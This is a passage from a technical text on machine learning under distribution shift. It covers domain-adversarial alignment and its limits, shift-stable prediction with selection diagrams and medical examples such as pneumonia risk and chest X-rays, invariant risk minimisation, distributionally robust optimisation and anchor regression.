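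Another feature, with z = 2 − x for deployment inputs, would have worked. The two sets again match perfectly, but now the label is 1 in both when z is above 1/2. Both features give a d of 0 and allow a training error of 0, so DANN's objective does not favour the one that works. Only deployment labels, or some knowledge of how the two sets correspond, could distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that matching the inputs "cannot create labels where there is no source information".

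The original problem satisfied covariate shift, since no input occurs in both sets. Covariate shift no longer held with the feature, because it gave the same z to inputs with different labels. Zhao and colleagues also proved a version of the bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the true labelling rules in training and deployment. That term is easier to interpret, and it is zero under covariate shift. However, covariate shift has to hold for the features, and checking this again requires deployment labels.

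### When label frequencies differ

Perfect alignment causes errors if the labels are not equally common in the two distributions. Suppose 50% of guests are ill at one banquet and 10% at another, and a developer perfectly aligns the features of the two groups. The model's predictions depend only on the features, so it must declare the same share of guests ill at both banquets. If it is always right at the first, it declares 50% ill at the second and is wrong about at least 40% of the guests there. Declaring a different share ill can shift errors from one banquet to the other, but the two error rates always add up to at least 40%.

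Zhao and colleagues proved a more general limit that also covers imperfect alignment:

R_training(h) + R_deployment(h) ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²,

provided D_labels is at least as large as D_features. D_labels is the distance between the two distributions of labels, and D_features is the distance between the two distributions of features. Both use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the banquets with perfect alignment, this gives a combined error of at least 7.3%. That is much weaker than the 40% from direct counting, but the formula shows what a developer must give up. If label frequencies differ, the features have to differ too, or the model will make errors.

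The limit does not account for alignments that fail for other reasons. In the example with total failure, half the labels are 1 in both sets, so the formula gives a minimum combined error of 0, although the true combined error is 1.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairings of three sets of digit images, whose label frequencies differ. Accuracy on the deployment images rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept improving. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the different label frequencies. The results fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the network had gradually matched some digits in the training images with different digits in the deployment images.

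Several researchers have responded by requiring less than a perfect match. If features separate ill guests from healthy ones, their distributions differ between the two banquets, but every kind of guest at the second banquet also attended the first. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* therefore measures how far the training features cover the deployment features, without requiring them to be equally common. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) trains networks towards a similar one-sided match and proves that it is sufficient under stated assumptions. Bouvier and colleagues reweight the training features before aligning them. When they strongly altered the label frequencies in two image benchmarks, standard alignment performed considerably worse, but their method remained robust.

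Another method aligns the features separately for each label. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) does something similar for models that count objects in images, to preserve real differences in density between two sets of images. Because the deployment labels are missing, the method has to use the model's own guesses instead, as the method of Bouvier and colleagues also does. This works if most of the guesses are right. In the total-failure example, every guess is wrong but the features still match perfectly within each guessed label, so the method would correct nothing.

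### Assumptions that fill the gap

Since the data cannot determine λ, a guarantee has to come from knowledge about the problem. One useful assumption is that nearby inputs usually have the same label, which rules out the troublesome world in the odd-and-even example. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) reviews a version that allows exceptions, as long as the boundaries between labels mostly run through regions with few inputs. If covariate shift and enough overlap also hold, giving each deployment input the label of its nearest training example is guaranteed to work. This method needs a lot of data when there are many input variables. With ten, halving the part of the error bound that depends on sample size takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

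If the labels are nearly deterministic, a limit on the density ratio may be enough to bound the deployment error. Under covariate shift, a model whose training error is 1% has a deployment error of at most 5% if no input is more than five times as common in deployment as in training. The developer can apply this rule without deployment data, but needs some reason to believe the factor of five. The rule is of little use for noisy labels, because a training error of 20% would give a bound of 100%.

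A different approach, from Rosenfeld and Garg's *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), assumes that the true labels are not the worst case for the model. They take a finished model and train a second one, the critic, to agree with it on training inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment inputs. If the true labels differ from the model's predictions no more than the critic's do, the critic's extra disagreement on deployment inputs limits how much the model's error can rise. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, noticed that where the two sets of inputs overlap, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the model, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. Their version ignores disagreement there, and in their experiments it gave tighter limits that still held reliably.

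Both versions set λ to zero by assuming that the same labelling rule applies in training and deployment. In the star-rating example, the training and deployment reviews are identical, so a critic cannot agree with the model on one set and disagree on the other. The method would predict almost no error, although the true error is 15%.

Restricting the kind of shift can fully make up for missing labels. Under prior shift, the standard example, only the label frequencies are unknown. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) analyses a harder case, in which the training data lack one group. Suppose they include healthy women but no women with the disease, while the deployment data include both, without labels. The missing group's distribution of test results can be recovered if some range of results occurs in healthy women but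 never in ill women. If 20% of healthy women fall in that range in training, and 12% of all women do in deployment, then 60% of the women in deployment are healthy. Subtracting the healthy women's share of the test results, using their known distribution, leaves the distribution for ill women. The calculation fails if some ill women fall in that range, or if the distribution of healthy women's results has changed since training.

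Causal structure can play the same role when there are several training environments. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes that hidden variables generate the inputs, and separates them into causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects. It gives conditions under which labelled data from several environments identify these groups, and unlabelled inputs from a new environment then determine P(y|x) there. One condition is that the conditional distributions in every environment are mixtures of the same components, so that only the proportions are new. This extends the reasoning used for prior shift to a much larger family of changes, but a change outside that family can still go unnoticed.

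### A few deployment labels

One labelled deployment example would settle which of the two odd-and-even worlds is real. Real problems have more than two possibilities, but a small labelled sample can still rule out many of them. With few labels, the practical question is how to combine them with the much larger training set. Ben-David and colleagues analysed a weighted average of the two losses,

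α R_deployment(h) + (1 − α) R_training(h),

and showed that it differs from the deployment error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d + λ is 20 points, setting α to 0.75 limits this bias to 5 points. Raising α reduces the bias further but makes the result depend more on a handful of examples. In experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate values of α did better than using either dataset alone or weighting all examples equally.

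Another way to use the labels is to choose between models that rest on different assumptions. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) develops a theory of fine-tuning from several starting models, each adapted in a different way. Choosing between a few finished models takes far fewer labels than training a new one. With five candidates and 200 labelled deployment examples not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% chance that all five measured error rates are within 12 points of the true ones. That is too coarse to rank similar models, but it is enough to distinguish the two alignments in the total-failure example, since one is always right and the other always wrong.

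## Building predictors that are stable to declared shifts

Most of the methods so far need data from deployment, such as unlabelled inputs or a few labels. A company that hopes to sell a model to hospitals it has never dealt with has neither. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), by Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria, calls methods that wait for deployment data "reactive" and proposes a "proactive" approach. The developer declares in advance which parts of the data-generating process may change, then fits a predictor that provably does not depend on them. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms*, call such predictors "shift-stable". The guarantee covers changes of any size, but only to the declared parts, and only if the causal graph is correct.

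### Selection diagrams and the stability test

The declaration is a selection diagram, a kind of causal graph that Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011. It includes extra points called selection variables. An arrow from a selection variable S to a variable v means that the distribution of v given its direct causes may differ in any way between environments. Subbaswamy and Saria call v a mutable variable. The diagram therefore describes a set of environments that have the same arrows and differ only in how they generate the mutable variables.

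A distribution P(y|z), where z is the chosen set of features, is stable if it is the same in every environment in the set. To test this, the developer checks whether the label is independent of every selection variable given the features:

P(y|z) = P(y|z, S).

We can answer this from the diagram alone, using the rules of d-separation. In the chocolate example, a subsidy changes how chocolate consumption, x, depends on wealth, z, so the diagram is S → x ← z → y. If the model uses only chocolate consumption, it conditions on a common effect of S and z. This opens the path from S to y, so the predictor fails the test. Adding wealth to the model blocks the path at z, and the predictor passes.

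Covariate shift and prior shift have the two simplest diagrams. Under covariate shift (S → x → y), conditioning on x blocks the path from the selection variable S to the label y. No choice of features can separate S from y under prior shift (S → y → x), because S points directly at y.

### Asthma and intensive care

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that produced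 the pattern.

In a selection diagram, arrows run from asthma to care, from asthma to death, and from care to death. The hospital's admission policy can change, so S points to care. The data include each patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and X-ray, but not the care that followed. The path S → care → death is therefore open, and the model fails the test. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25% die at home. If 95% of them go to intensive care, the risk in the data is 6%. If the hospital starts sending them all home, the risk rises to 25%.

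Caruana and colleagues mention deleting the asthma feature as one possible repair. The model would then rate asthmatic patients like other patients, which is safer, but the path through care would still be open. Adding care as a feature blocks that path and lets a doctor ask for the risk if the patient stays at home. Estimating that risk requires data on asthmatic patients who stayed at home, and there were few. Adding care also fails if doctors chose the care partly on an unrecorded impression of how ill the patient was. Care is then a common effect of the policy and the severity of the illness, so conditioning on it opens a new path from S to death.

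The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 of the patients. It showed the same effect for asthma and made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain look protective too, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can correct such a model by hand but has to notice each pattern first, whereas a developer who declares the admission policy mutable does not have to know which diseases it affects.

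### Marks on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems and tested them on a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it.

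| Model and test scans | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained on both systems, tested on new scans from both | 0.931 |
| The same model, Mount Sinai scans only | 0.805 |
| The same model, National Institutes of Health scans only | 0.733 |
| The same model, scans from Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking by hospital system alone, scans from both | 0.861 |

Much of the 0.931 evidently came from telling the hospitals apart. A network trained to identify the source of a scan was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two systems. When Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that pneumonia was about ten times as common at one system as at the other, performance on new scans from the same systems improved, but performance on the Indiana scans did not.

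Subbaswamy and colleagues draw a simplified graph of the problem for departments within a hospital. The department affects both how likely a patient is to have pneumonia and the style of the image, such as its orientation, colouring and any printed marks. The rules for style vary between hospitals, so S points to style. If the department is unrecorded, a model that uses style fails the test, because style is a common effect of S and the department.

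Suppose pneumonia appears in 30% of ward scans and 10% of emergency department scans, and each department takes half the scans. Technicians mark 90% of ward scans and 10% of emergency scans. A marked scan has a 28% chance of showing pneumonia, and an unmarked one 12%. At a hospital that marks 10% of ward scans and 90% of emergency scans, these two figures swap. If the model also receives the department, the chance of pneumonia before looking at the lungs is 30% for a ward scan and 10% for an emergency scan, whether or not the scan is marked, so a change in marking practice doesn't affect it.

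This repair handles only the declared change. If the share of ward patients with pneumonia also differs between hospitals, as it did between the hospital systems in the study, S also has an arrow to the label, and adding the department no longer gives a stable predictor.

If nobody recorded the department, the developer can leave the mark out of the features, but a network that takes the whole image as input still receives it. The developer can also weight each training scan by the inverse of P(mark|label). In this example, 70% of scans with pneumonia have the mark, as do 45% of the others. After weighting, marked scans make up half the weight of each group, so the mark no longer predicts the label, although the network can still use it to interpret the rest of the image. Weighting requires a record of which scans have the mark.

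Dermatologists' pen marks on photographs of skin lesions cause a similar problem, and Butler and colleagues suggest using an image generator to paint over them before training. That may not be enough for X-rays, because a network that identifies the hospital almost perfectly may be relying on subtler differences than a visible label.

### Three ways to remove unstable information

The three ways to make a predictor stable are conditioning, which means choosing features that pass the test; intervening, as in weighting the scans; and computing counterfactuals. An example in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) shows how they differ.

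A model has to predict lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. Prescription policies vary between hospitals, so aspirin is the mutable variable. Using either aspirin or chest pain as a feature opens the path from S through aspirin and smoking to cancer. The only stable choice is to use no features and predict the average risk for everyone.

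Intervening keeps more. The developer calculates what the data would look like if something outside the system had set each patient's aspirin use, which is written do(aspirin). In the graph, this deletes every arrow into aspirin, including those from smoking and from S. The result is

P(cancer|pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain|cancer, aspirin).

Both factors on the right are the same at every hospital in the set, and the developer can estimate both from training data. The method drops only the factor that describes who gets aspirin.

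Suppose half the patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer, so 10% of all patients have it. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain. Aspirin halves both chest pain rates. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and another hospital does the reverse.

| Patient | Cancer risk, training hospital | Cancer risk, reversed policy | Prediction after intervening |
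|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, pain | 41.0% | 18.0% | 30.8% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 10.4% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| No aspirin, pain | 18.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% |
| No aspirin, no pain | 1.4% | 4.2% | 2.7% |

The predictions in the last column account for the fact that the absence of pain is weaker evidence of health in somebody who takes aspirin, but not for the fact that aspirin use is a sign of smoking. They don't match the true risks at either hospital, and would be exactly right only where doctors prescribe aspirin without regard to smoking. A stable predictor estimates the same quantity everywhere, but it is not necessarily accurate everywhere.

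Intervening can also work when the label is mutable. In the flu clinic, it would keep the chance of a fever for each diagnosis and discard the share of patients with flu. The predictor would then give every patient with a fever the epidemic's 89% probability of flu, even in ordinary times, when the true figure is 47%.

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same patient under other conditions. Suppose a medicine lowers every patient's temperature by exactly 1 °C, and hospitals differ in who receives it. A patient who took it and has a temperature of 38 °C would have had 39 °C without it. *Counterfactual Normalization* gives the model corrected values like this one. Counterfactuals can also remove a single unstable arrow into a variable, whereas intervening on the variable removes all of them. If a laboratory value has one unstable cause and shares another, stable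 cause with the disease, only the counterfactual method keeps the information from the stable cause.

| Method | Effect on the graph | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Blocks unstable paths, often with stable paths through the same variables | Training data on the chosen features |
| Intervening | Deletes all arrows into the mutable variables | The distribution must be identifiable |
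| Computing counterfactuals | Deletes or replaces single arrows | Usually also the form of the equations, such as linearity |

A distribution is identifiable if the graph and the training data determine it uniquely. Unobserved common causes can prevent this. Counterfactuals require stronger assumptions because even experiments generally cannot confirm them. For example, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a medicine.

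Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that the three methods form a hierarchy, in which each method can express every stable distribution that the methods above it in the table can. If no features pass the test, a stable interventional distribution may still exist. The "graph surgery" algorithm from Subbaswamy and colleagues finds a stable interventional predictor whenever there is one. The 2022 journal version of the framework paper lists an equivalent algorithm for counterfactuals as an open problem.

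### Learning the graph from several environments

Both guarantees assume that the graph is correct. Suppose smoking also causes chest pain directly, and the developer left out that arrow. P(pain|cancer, aspirin) then depends on how many of the patients smoke. Among aspirin users without cancer, 77% smoke at the training hospital and 17% at the hospital with the reversed policy, so this probability differs between the hospitals even though the developer believed it was stable.

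Independence tests on data from one hospital could not reveal this mistake, because cancer, aspirin and pain are all related to one another with or without the missing arrow. The mistake could show up in data from two hospitals with different policies, because pain would be more common at one of them even among patients with the same cancer status and aspirin use.

Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, use several environments in this way, so that the developer need not know the full graph. The method has three steps:

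1. **Learn a partial graph.** The developer pools the data from all environments and adds a variable that records where each case came from. An algorithm called FCI tests which variables are independent given others. It uses the results to decide which pairs to connect and, where possible, which way the arrows point. The developer adds the rule that nothing can cause the environment. The result is a "partial ancestral graph", which marks the end of a line with a circle where the data allow either an arrowhead or a tail.
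2. **Declare the mutable variables.** Lines from the environment variable show which mechanisms may have differed between the training environments. The developer can protect against all of these changes or only some. With a single training environment, the choice has to come from knowledge of the subject.
3. **Search for a stable distribution.** For each subset of features, the method checks whether P(y|features, do(mutable variables)) is identifiable in every full graph that fits the partial one. It keeps the distribution whose model has the lowest error on training data held out from fitting.

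Step 1 assumes "faithfulness", which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. Two effects that cancel exactly would break this assumption, and in a small sample two effects that nearly cancel can make the tests give wrong results. If the tests give the right partial graph, the chosen predictor is stable whichever full graph is true.

The search in step 3 grows exponentially with the number of features. With 18 features there are 262,144 subsets to check, and with 40 there are more than a trillion. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Subbaswamy and Saria suggest greedy searches, or discarding unpromising features first. Either approach could miss the best predictor, but any predictor that passes the check is still stable.

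### Predicting deaths in three hospitals

Hospital records reflect how doctors work as well as how ill patients are. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a study in which, for 68% of laboratory tests, the time of the test predicted death within three years better than the result did. Subbaswamy and Saria therefore tried I-SPEC on 24,787 intensive care patients from three hospitals, using 17 recorded features. They added a simulated feature, the time of day of laboratory tests. Morning tests were associated with death at Hospital 1 and night tests at Hospital 3, while test time had no association with death at Hospital 2.

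The partial graph connected the environment to 12 variables, all of which might have been mutable. Subbaswamy and Saria declared only two of them mutable, the time of tests and the type of admission. They compared the resulting model with an ordinary one and with a cautious one that protected against changes in all 12. All three were logistic regressions trained at Hospital 1.

| Model | Features used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
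|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Two changes declared | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| All 12 declared | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The figures are median AUCs over 100 random splits of the data. Compared with ordinary training, declaring two changes raised the AUC by 0.01 and 0.02 at the new hospitals and lowered it by 0.05 at the original one. Declaring everything lowered the AUC at every hospital, including the one where the simulated association had reversed, but it produced the most consistent ranking of patients. When the researchers trained each kind of model at two different hospitals and compared how the two versions ranked the same patients, the median rank correlation was 0.90 with everything declared, 0.86 with two declared changes, and 0.82 with ordinary training.

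The test conditions favoured I-SPEC. The researchers created the most damaging shift themselves and then declared it, and they learned the graph from all three hospitals, including the two they treated as new. Neither stable model used the time of tests or the type of admission, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether intervening on a variable works better than leaving it out.

Subbaswamy and Saria left bodily measurements such as bicarbonate undeclared because differences in them may reflect differences in treatment, and they think a prediction should take treatment into account. That aim is reasonable, but a fixed model cannot fully achieve it, because it will still apply the relation it learned at Hospital 1 even if another hospital's treatment changes what a bicarbonate level implies about the risk of death.

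### How large a shift must be

In a second experiment, Subbaswamy and Saria simulated data to find out how the size of a shift affects the comparison. The label y depends on a recorded input, x₃, and an unrecorded one, u. Another input, x₁, equals αu plus noise, and a third, x₂, equals 0.2y − x₁ plus noise. Only α varies between environments. The training data came from two environments, one with α = 4 and the other with α = 8.

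The ordinary model uses all three inputs. The conditional model can use only x₃. The interventional model also uses x₂, after removing the effect of x₁. With unlimited training data, the equations imply these mean squared errors:

| α in deployment | Ordinary | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 4 (training) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
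| 8 (training) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 17 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The interventional model does better than the ordinary one only when α is below about 1.5 or above about 12.1. Between those values, its error is up to eight times the ordinary model's. The conditional model does better than the ordinary one only when α is below about −1.0 or above about 14.7. For a developer who expects new environments to be about as varied as the training ones, the ordinary model is the better choice here, even though its relation to the label is unstable. These thresholds depend on the chosen equations and would differ in another problem.

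Subbaswamy and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 278,947 emergency department visits, about 2% of which led to sepsis. The unstable feature was whether doctors ordered a lactate test. Doctors order it more often for patients who turn out to have sepsis, but policies differ. The researchers reweighted the evaluation data to imitate a hundred hospitals that differed only in this policy. All three kinds of stable model beat the ordinary one once the odds that a patient with sepsis got the test were less than about 2.7 times the odds for other patients. The stable models could therefore do better even when patients with sepsis were still more likely to get the test.

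The counterfactual model in this test could replace an arrow as well as delete it. Its training alternated between finding the ordering policy that was hardest for the current model and refitting the model to that policy. The resulting model had the lowest worst-case error, measured by the Brier score, and nearly the same error under every policy. But its worst case was only slightly better than that of the interventional model, whose error fell noticeably when doctors tested patients with sepsis more often. The researchers conclude that the interventional model might be preferable on average. The interventional model was also better under every policy when they measured log loss instead, because the hardest policy depends on the loss function.

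### Results when nobody knows the graph

In simulations and reweighted data, researchers know that only the declared mechanism has changed, but they can't be sure of this with real shifts. In the paper with the aspirin example, Subbaswamy and colleagues also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather over two years, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth. They guessed the causal graph and declared temperature, humidity and wind speed mutable. Their interventional model had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. Ordinary regression beat it in four tests and had a slightly lower average error (33.9 compared with 34.7). In the interventional model's worst test, its error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression. The most accurate method overall needed no causal graph. It learned from the differences between seasons and guarded against shifts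 of limited size.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested the simpler causal strategy of using only features that cause the label. Predictors that used all the features were more accurate than causal ones in both the training domain and new domains. Adding features that are effects of the label to the causal features also improved accuracy in new domains. The paper doesn't test declared shifts directly, because a selection diagram allows effects of the label as features as long as their mechanisms are stable. But the results suggest that discarding information on causal grounds can reduce accuracy more than real shifts do.

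Butler and colleagues (2026) warn that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. They recommend using stable features to build a baseline, which they describe as a lower bound on performance in deployment. Unstable features may still help, but nobody can verify that in advance.

Even that baseline can get worse when the graph is correct. Suppose a stable feature divides patients into a group with a 1% risk and a group with a 50% risk. If the second group grows from 10% to 60% of patients, the lowest achievable error rate rises from 5.9% to 30.4%, although the risk within each group has not changed.

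## Learning stability from several environments or a worst case

A developer who can't draw a reliable causal graph may still have data from several hospitals, countries or years. I-SPEC used such data to recover part of the graph, but two other families of methods don't need a graph. One looks for a relation between inputs and label that is the same in every training environment, and assumes that it will hold in new ones. The other minimises the highest loss across a stated set of possible deployment distributions.

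### Invariant causal prediction

If nothing interferes with how a label arises, its distribution given all its direct causes stays the same, whatever happens to the other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this property in reverse, to find the causes. The linear version of their method assumes that some set S of inputs satisfies

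y = μ + γ·x_S + ε,

with the same coefficients and the same distribution of the noise ε in every environment, and with ε independent of x_S. The method tests this condition for every subset of the inputs and keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

The true set of causes passes with high probability, say 95%, and when it does, every input the method keeps is a real cause. The developer need not know which variables changed between environments. The assumed relation holds however much the inputs change, but not if there is a change in how the label arises, including its noise level.

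The method learns nothing from environments that don't differ. If a developer splits one hospital's records at random into two "environments", even an empty set of inputs will usually pass the test, so the method selects no inputs. It may also select only some of the causes, and Peters and colleagues point out that an incomplete set of causes may not predict equally well everywhere. The method is therefore safer for identifying causes than for building a predictor.

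### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets of inputs makes little sense for images, because a single pixel does not cause anything. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead let the model construct features Φ(x), and require one classifier w to be the best possible classifier of those features in every training environment:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

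subject to w minimising R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

R_e is the loss in environment e, and the sum runs over the training environments. For squared error and log loss, the constraint means that cases with the same features have the same average label in every environment. Domain-adversarial training instead makes the distribution of features the same in every environment, without comparing their labels.

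The constraint is hard to enforce because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a single number that multiplies its output. The derivative is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The objective penalizes a model that is too confident in one environment and not confident enough in another, and the size of the penalty depends on λ. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

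Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. They labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
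|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but no single level of confidence in colour suits both. The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each, so a model that uses only shape incurs no penalty.

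In theory, a predictor that is invariant across all permitted environments has the lowest worst-case loss. Arjovsky and colleagues permit any change that leaves the average label for given causes the same and keeps the label's noise within a finite range. For example, the link between colour and label may reverse as long as the rule that turns digits into labels stays the same. However, the developer can only check invariance across the training environments.

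### Environments that are too alike or too few

If the colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, training would not have penalised a model for relying on colour. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports a related test of several methods, with colour and label correlated at +90%, +80% and −90% in different environments. Adding a fourth environment at +70% left accuracy in the worst environment far below the median, while adding one at −80% mostly closed that gap. The extra environment helped only when its correlation was reversed, which was the change that mattered later.

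The method can fail if there are too few training environments, even when they differ a lot. Suppose two unstable features have averages of 2 and 1 among positive cases in one environment, and 1 and 2 in another. Among negative cases the averages have the opposite sign, and each feature has independent normal noise with variance 1. The sum of the two features averages 3 among positive cases in both environments, so a classifier based on it is right 98% of the time in each and incurs no penalty. In a new environment with averages of −1 and −2, it is right only 2% of the time. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 3 would have shown that the sum is unstable.

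Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this. They assumed unlimited data and inputs that are linearly related to hidden, normally distributed features, some stable and some not. In this setting, invariant risk minimisation finds the best stable predictor if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best stable one. Developers rarely know how many unstable features there are, and images may have thousands.

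Without assuming linearity, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some model nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the best stable predictor on training data. But in environments far enough from the training ones, this model makes nearly the same predictions as an ordinarily trained one. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model, but it means that a low penalty is no evidence of stability far from the training data.

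The penalty can also enforce the wrong kind of invariance. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) used a version of the coloured-digits test in which colour was an effect of the label, with 5,000 training images per environment. Ordinary training scored 27.2% in the reversed environment, and invariant risk minimisation scored less. The paper's own method, which uses the data to choose between kinds of invariance, scored 45.2%, still worse than guessing. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the stable feature instead of the digit, and IRMv1 failed most clearly in that case.

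### Minimising the worst loss

Distributionally robust optimisation does not try to find a stable relation. The developer chooses a set U of distributions and minimises the highest expected loss in it:

minimise over h: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)].

The guarantee covers every distribution in U and none outside it, so the choice of U determines what the method can do. In the version for known groups, the developer minimises the highest average loss of any group:

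minimise over h: max over groups g of E[ℓ(h(x), y) | g].

Minimizing the loss on the worst group protects against any change in the groups' proportions, because the loss on a mixture of groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst one. It doesn't protect against changes within a group.

Suppose the groups are the two training environments of the coloured digits. In the worse of the two, a rule based on colour is right 80% of the time and one based on shape 75%, so the method selects the colour rule. In any mixture of the two environments, colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time, a range that excludes the test environment's 10%. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments.

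If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule is always wrong in two of them. The shape rule is right 75% of the time in all four, and no rule has a better worst case. The reversed environment is another mixture of these groups, so the shape rule is right 75% of the time there too. However, the developer has to know that colour matters and record it for every training image.

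For large neural networks, minimising the worst group's loss is not enough. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) observe that once a network fits every training example, it has almost no training loss in any group, so the method has nothing left to improve. The errors appear on new examples from the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong L2 penalty or stopped training early, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. The same remedies preserve the effect of importance weights.

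If the data has no recorded groups, the developer can assume a limit on how much more common any kind of case may become, and train the model for the worst case within that limit. If the limit is too high, the model's predictions become too cautious. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the model has no useful inputs and minimises squared error. If any kind of case may become up to twice as common, the disease rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and the prediction with the lowest worst-case error is 20%. If cases may become up to five times as common, that prediction rises to 50%. Predicting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25 whatever the disease rate, but if the rate stays at 10%, predicting 10% gives an error of only 0.09.

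Noisy groups can cause a similar problem. If one hospital's outcomes are harder to predict than the others', that hospital will have the highest loss under almost any model, and training will concentrate on it. Subtracting an estimate of each environment's unavoidable error before taking the maximum can prevent this, but someone has to supply the estimate.

### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (2018) limits the worst case to shifts that resemble the differences already present in the training data. An anchor is a variable from outside the system, such as an experimental batch or a period of time, that accounts for some of those differences. Only the training data need to include it. If the anchor simply records the environment, the method chooses the coefficients b of a linear model to minimise

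(average variance of y − b·x within environments) + γ × (average squared mean of y − b·x in each environment).

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary mean squared error. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that affect a whole environment. If the averages in a new environment move √γ times as far as in training, in the same directions, the model's mean error there grows by a factor of √γ and its square by a factor of γ. Setting γ to 9 therefore protects against shifts in those directions up to three times the typical size in training.

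These shifts can affect the inputs, the label or hidden common causes, as long as the anchor shifted them in training. The guarantee does not cover shifts in other directions or a change in the strength of a relation, such as the reversal in the coloured digits. But the developer can use γ to choose a point between ordinary training and full invariance, which is useful when new environments will probably differ only somewhat more than the old ones did.

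### Comparisons with ordinary training

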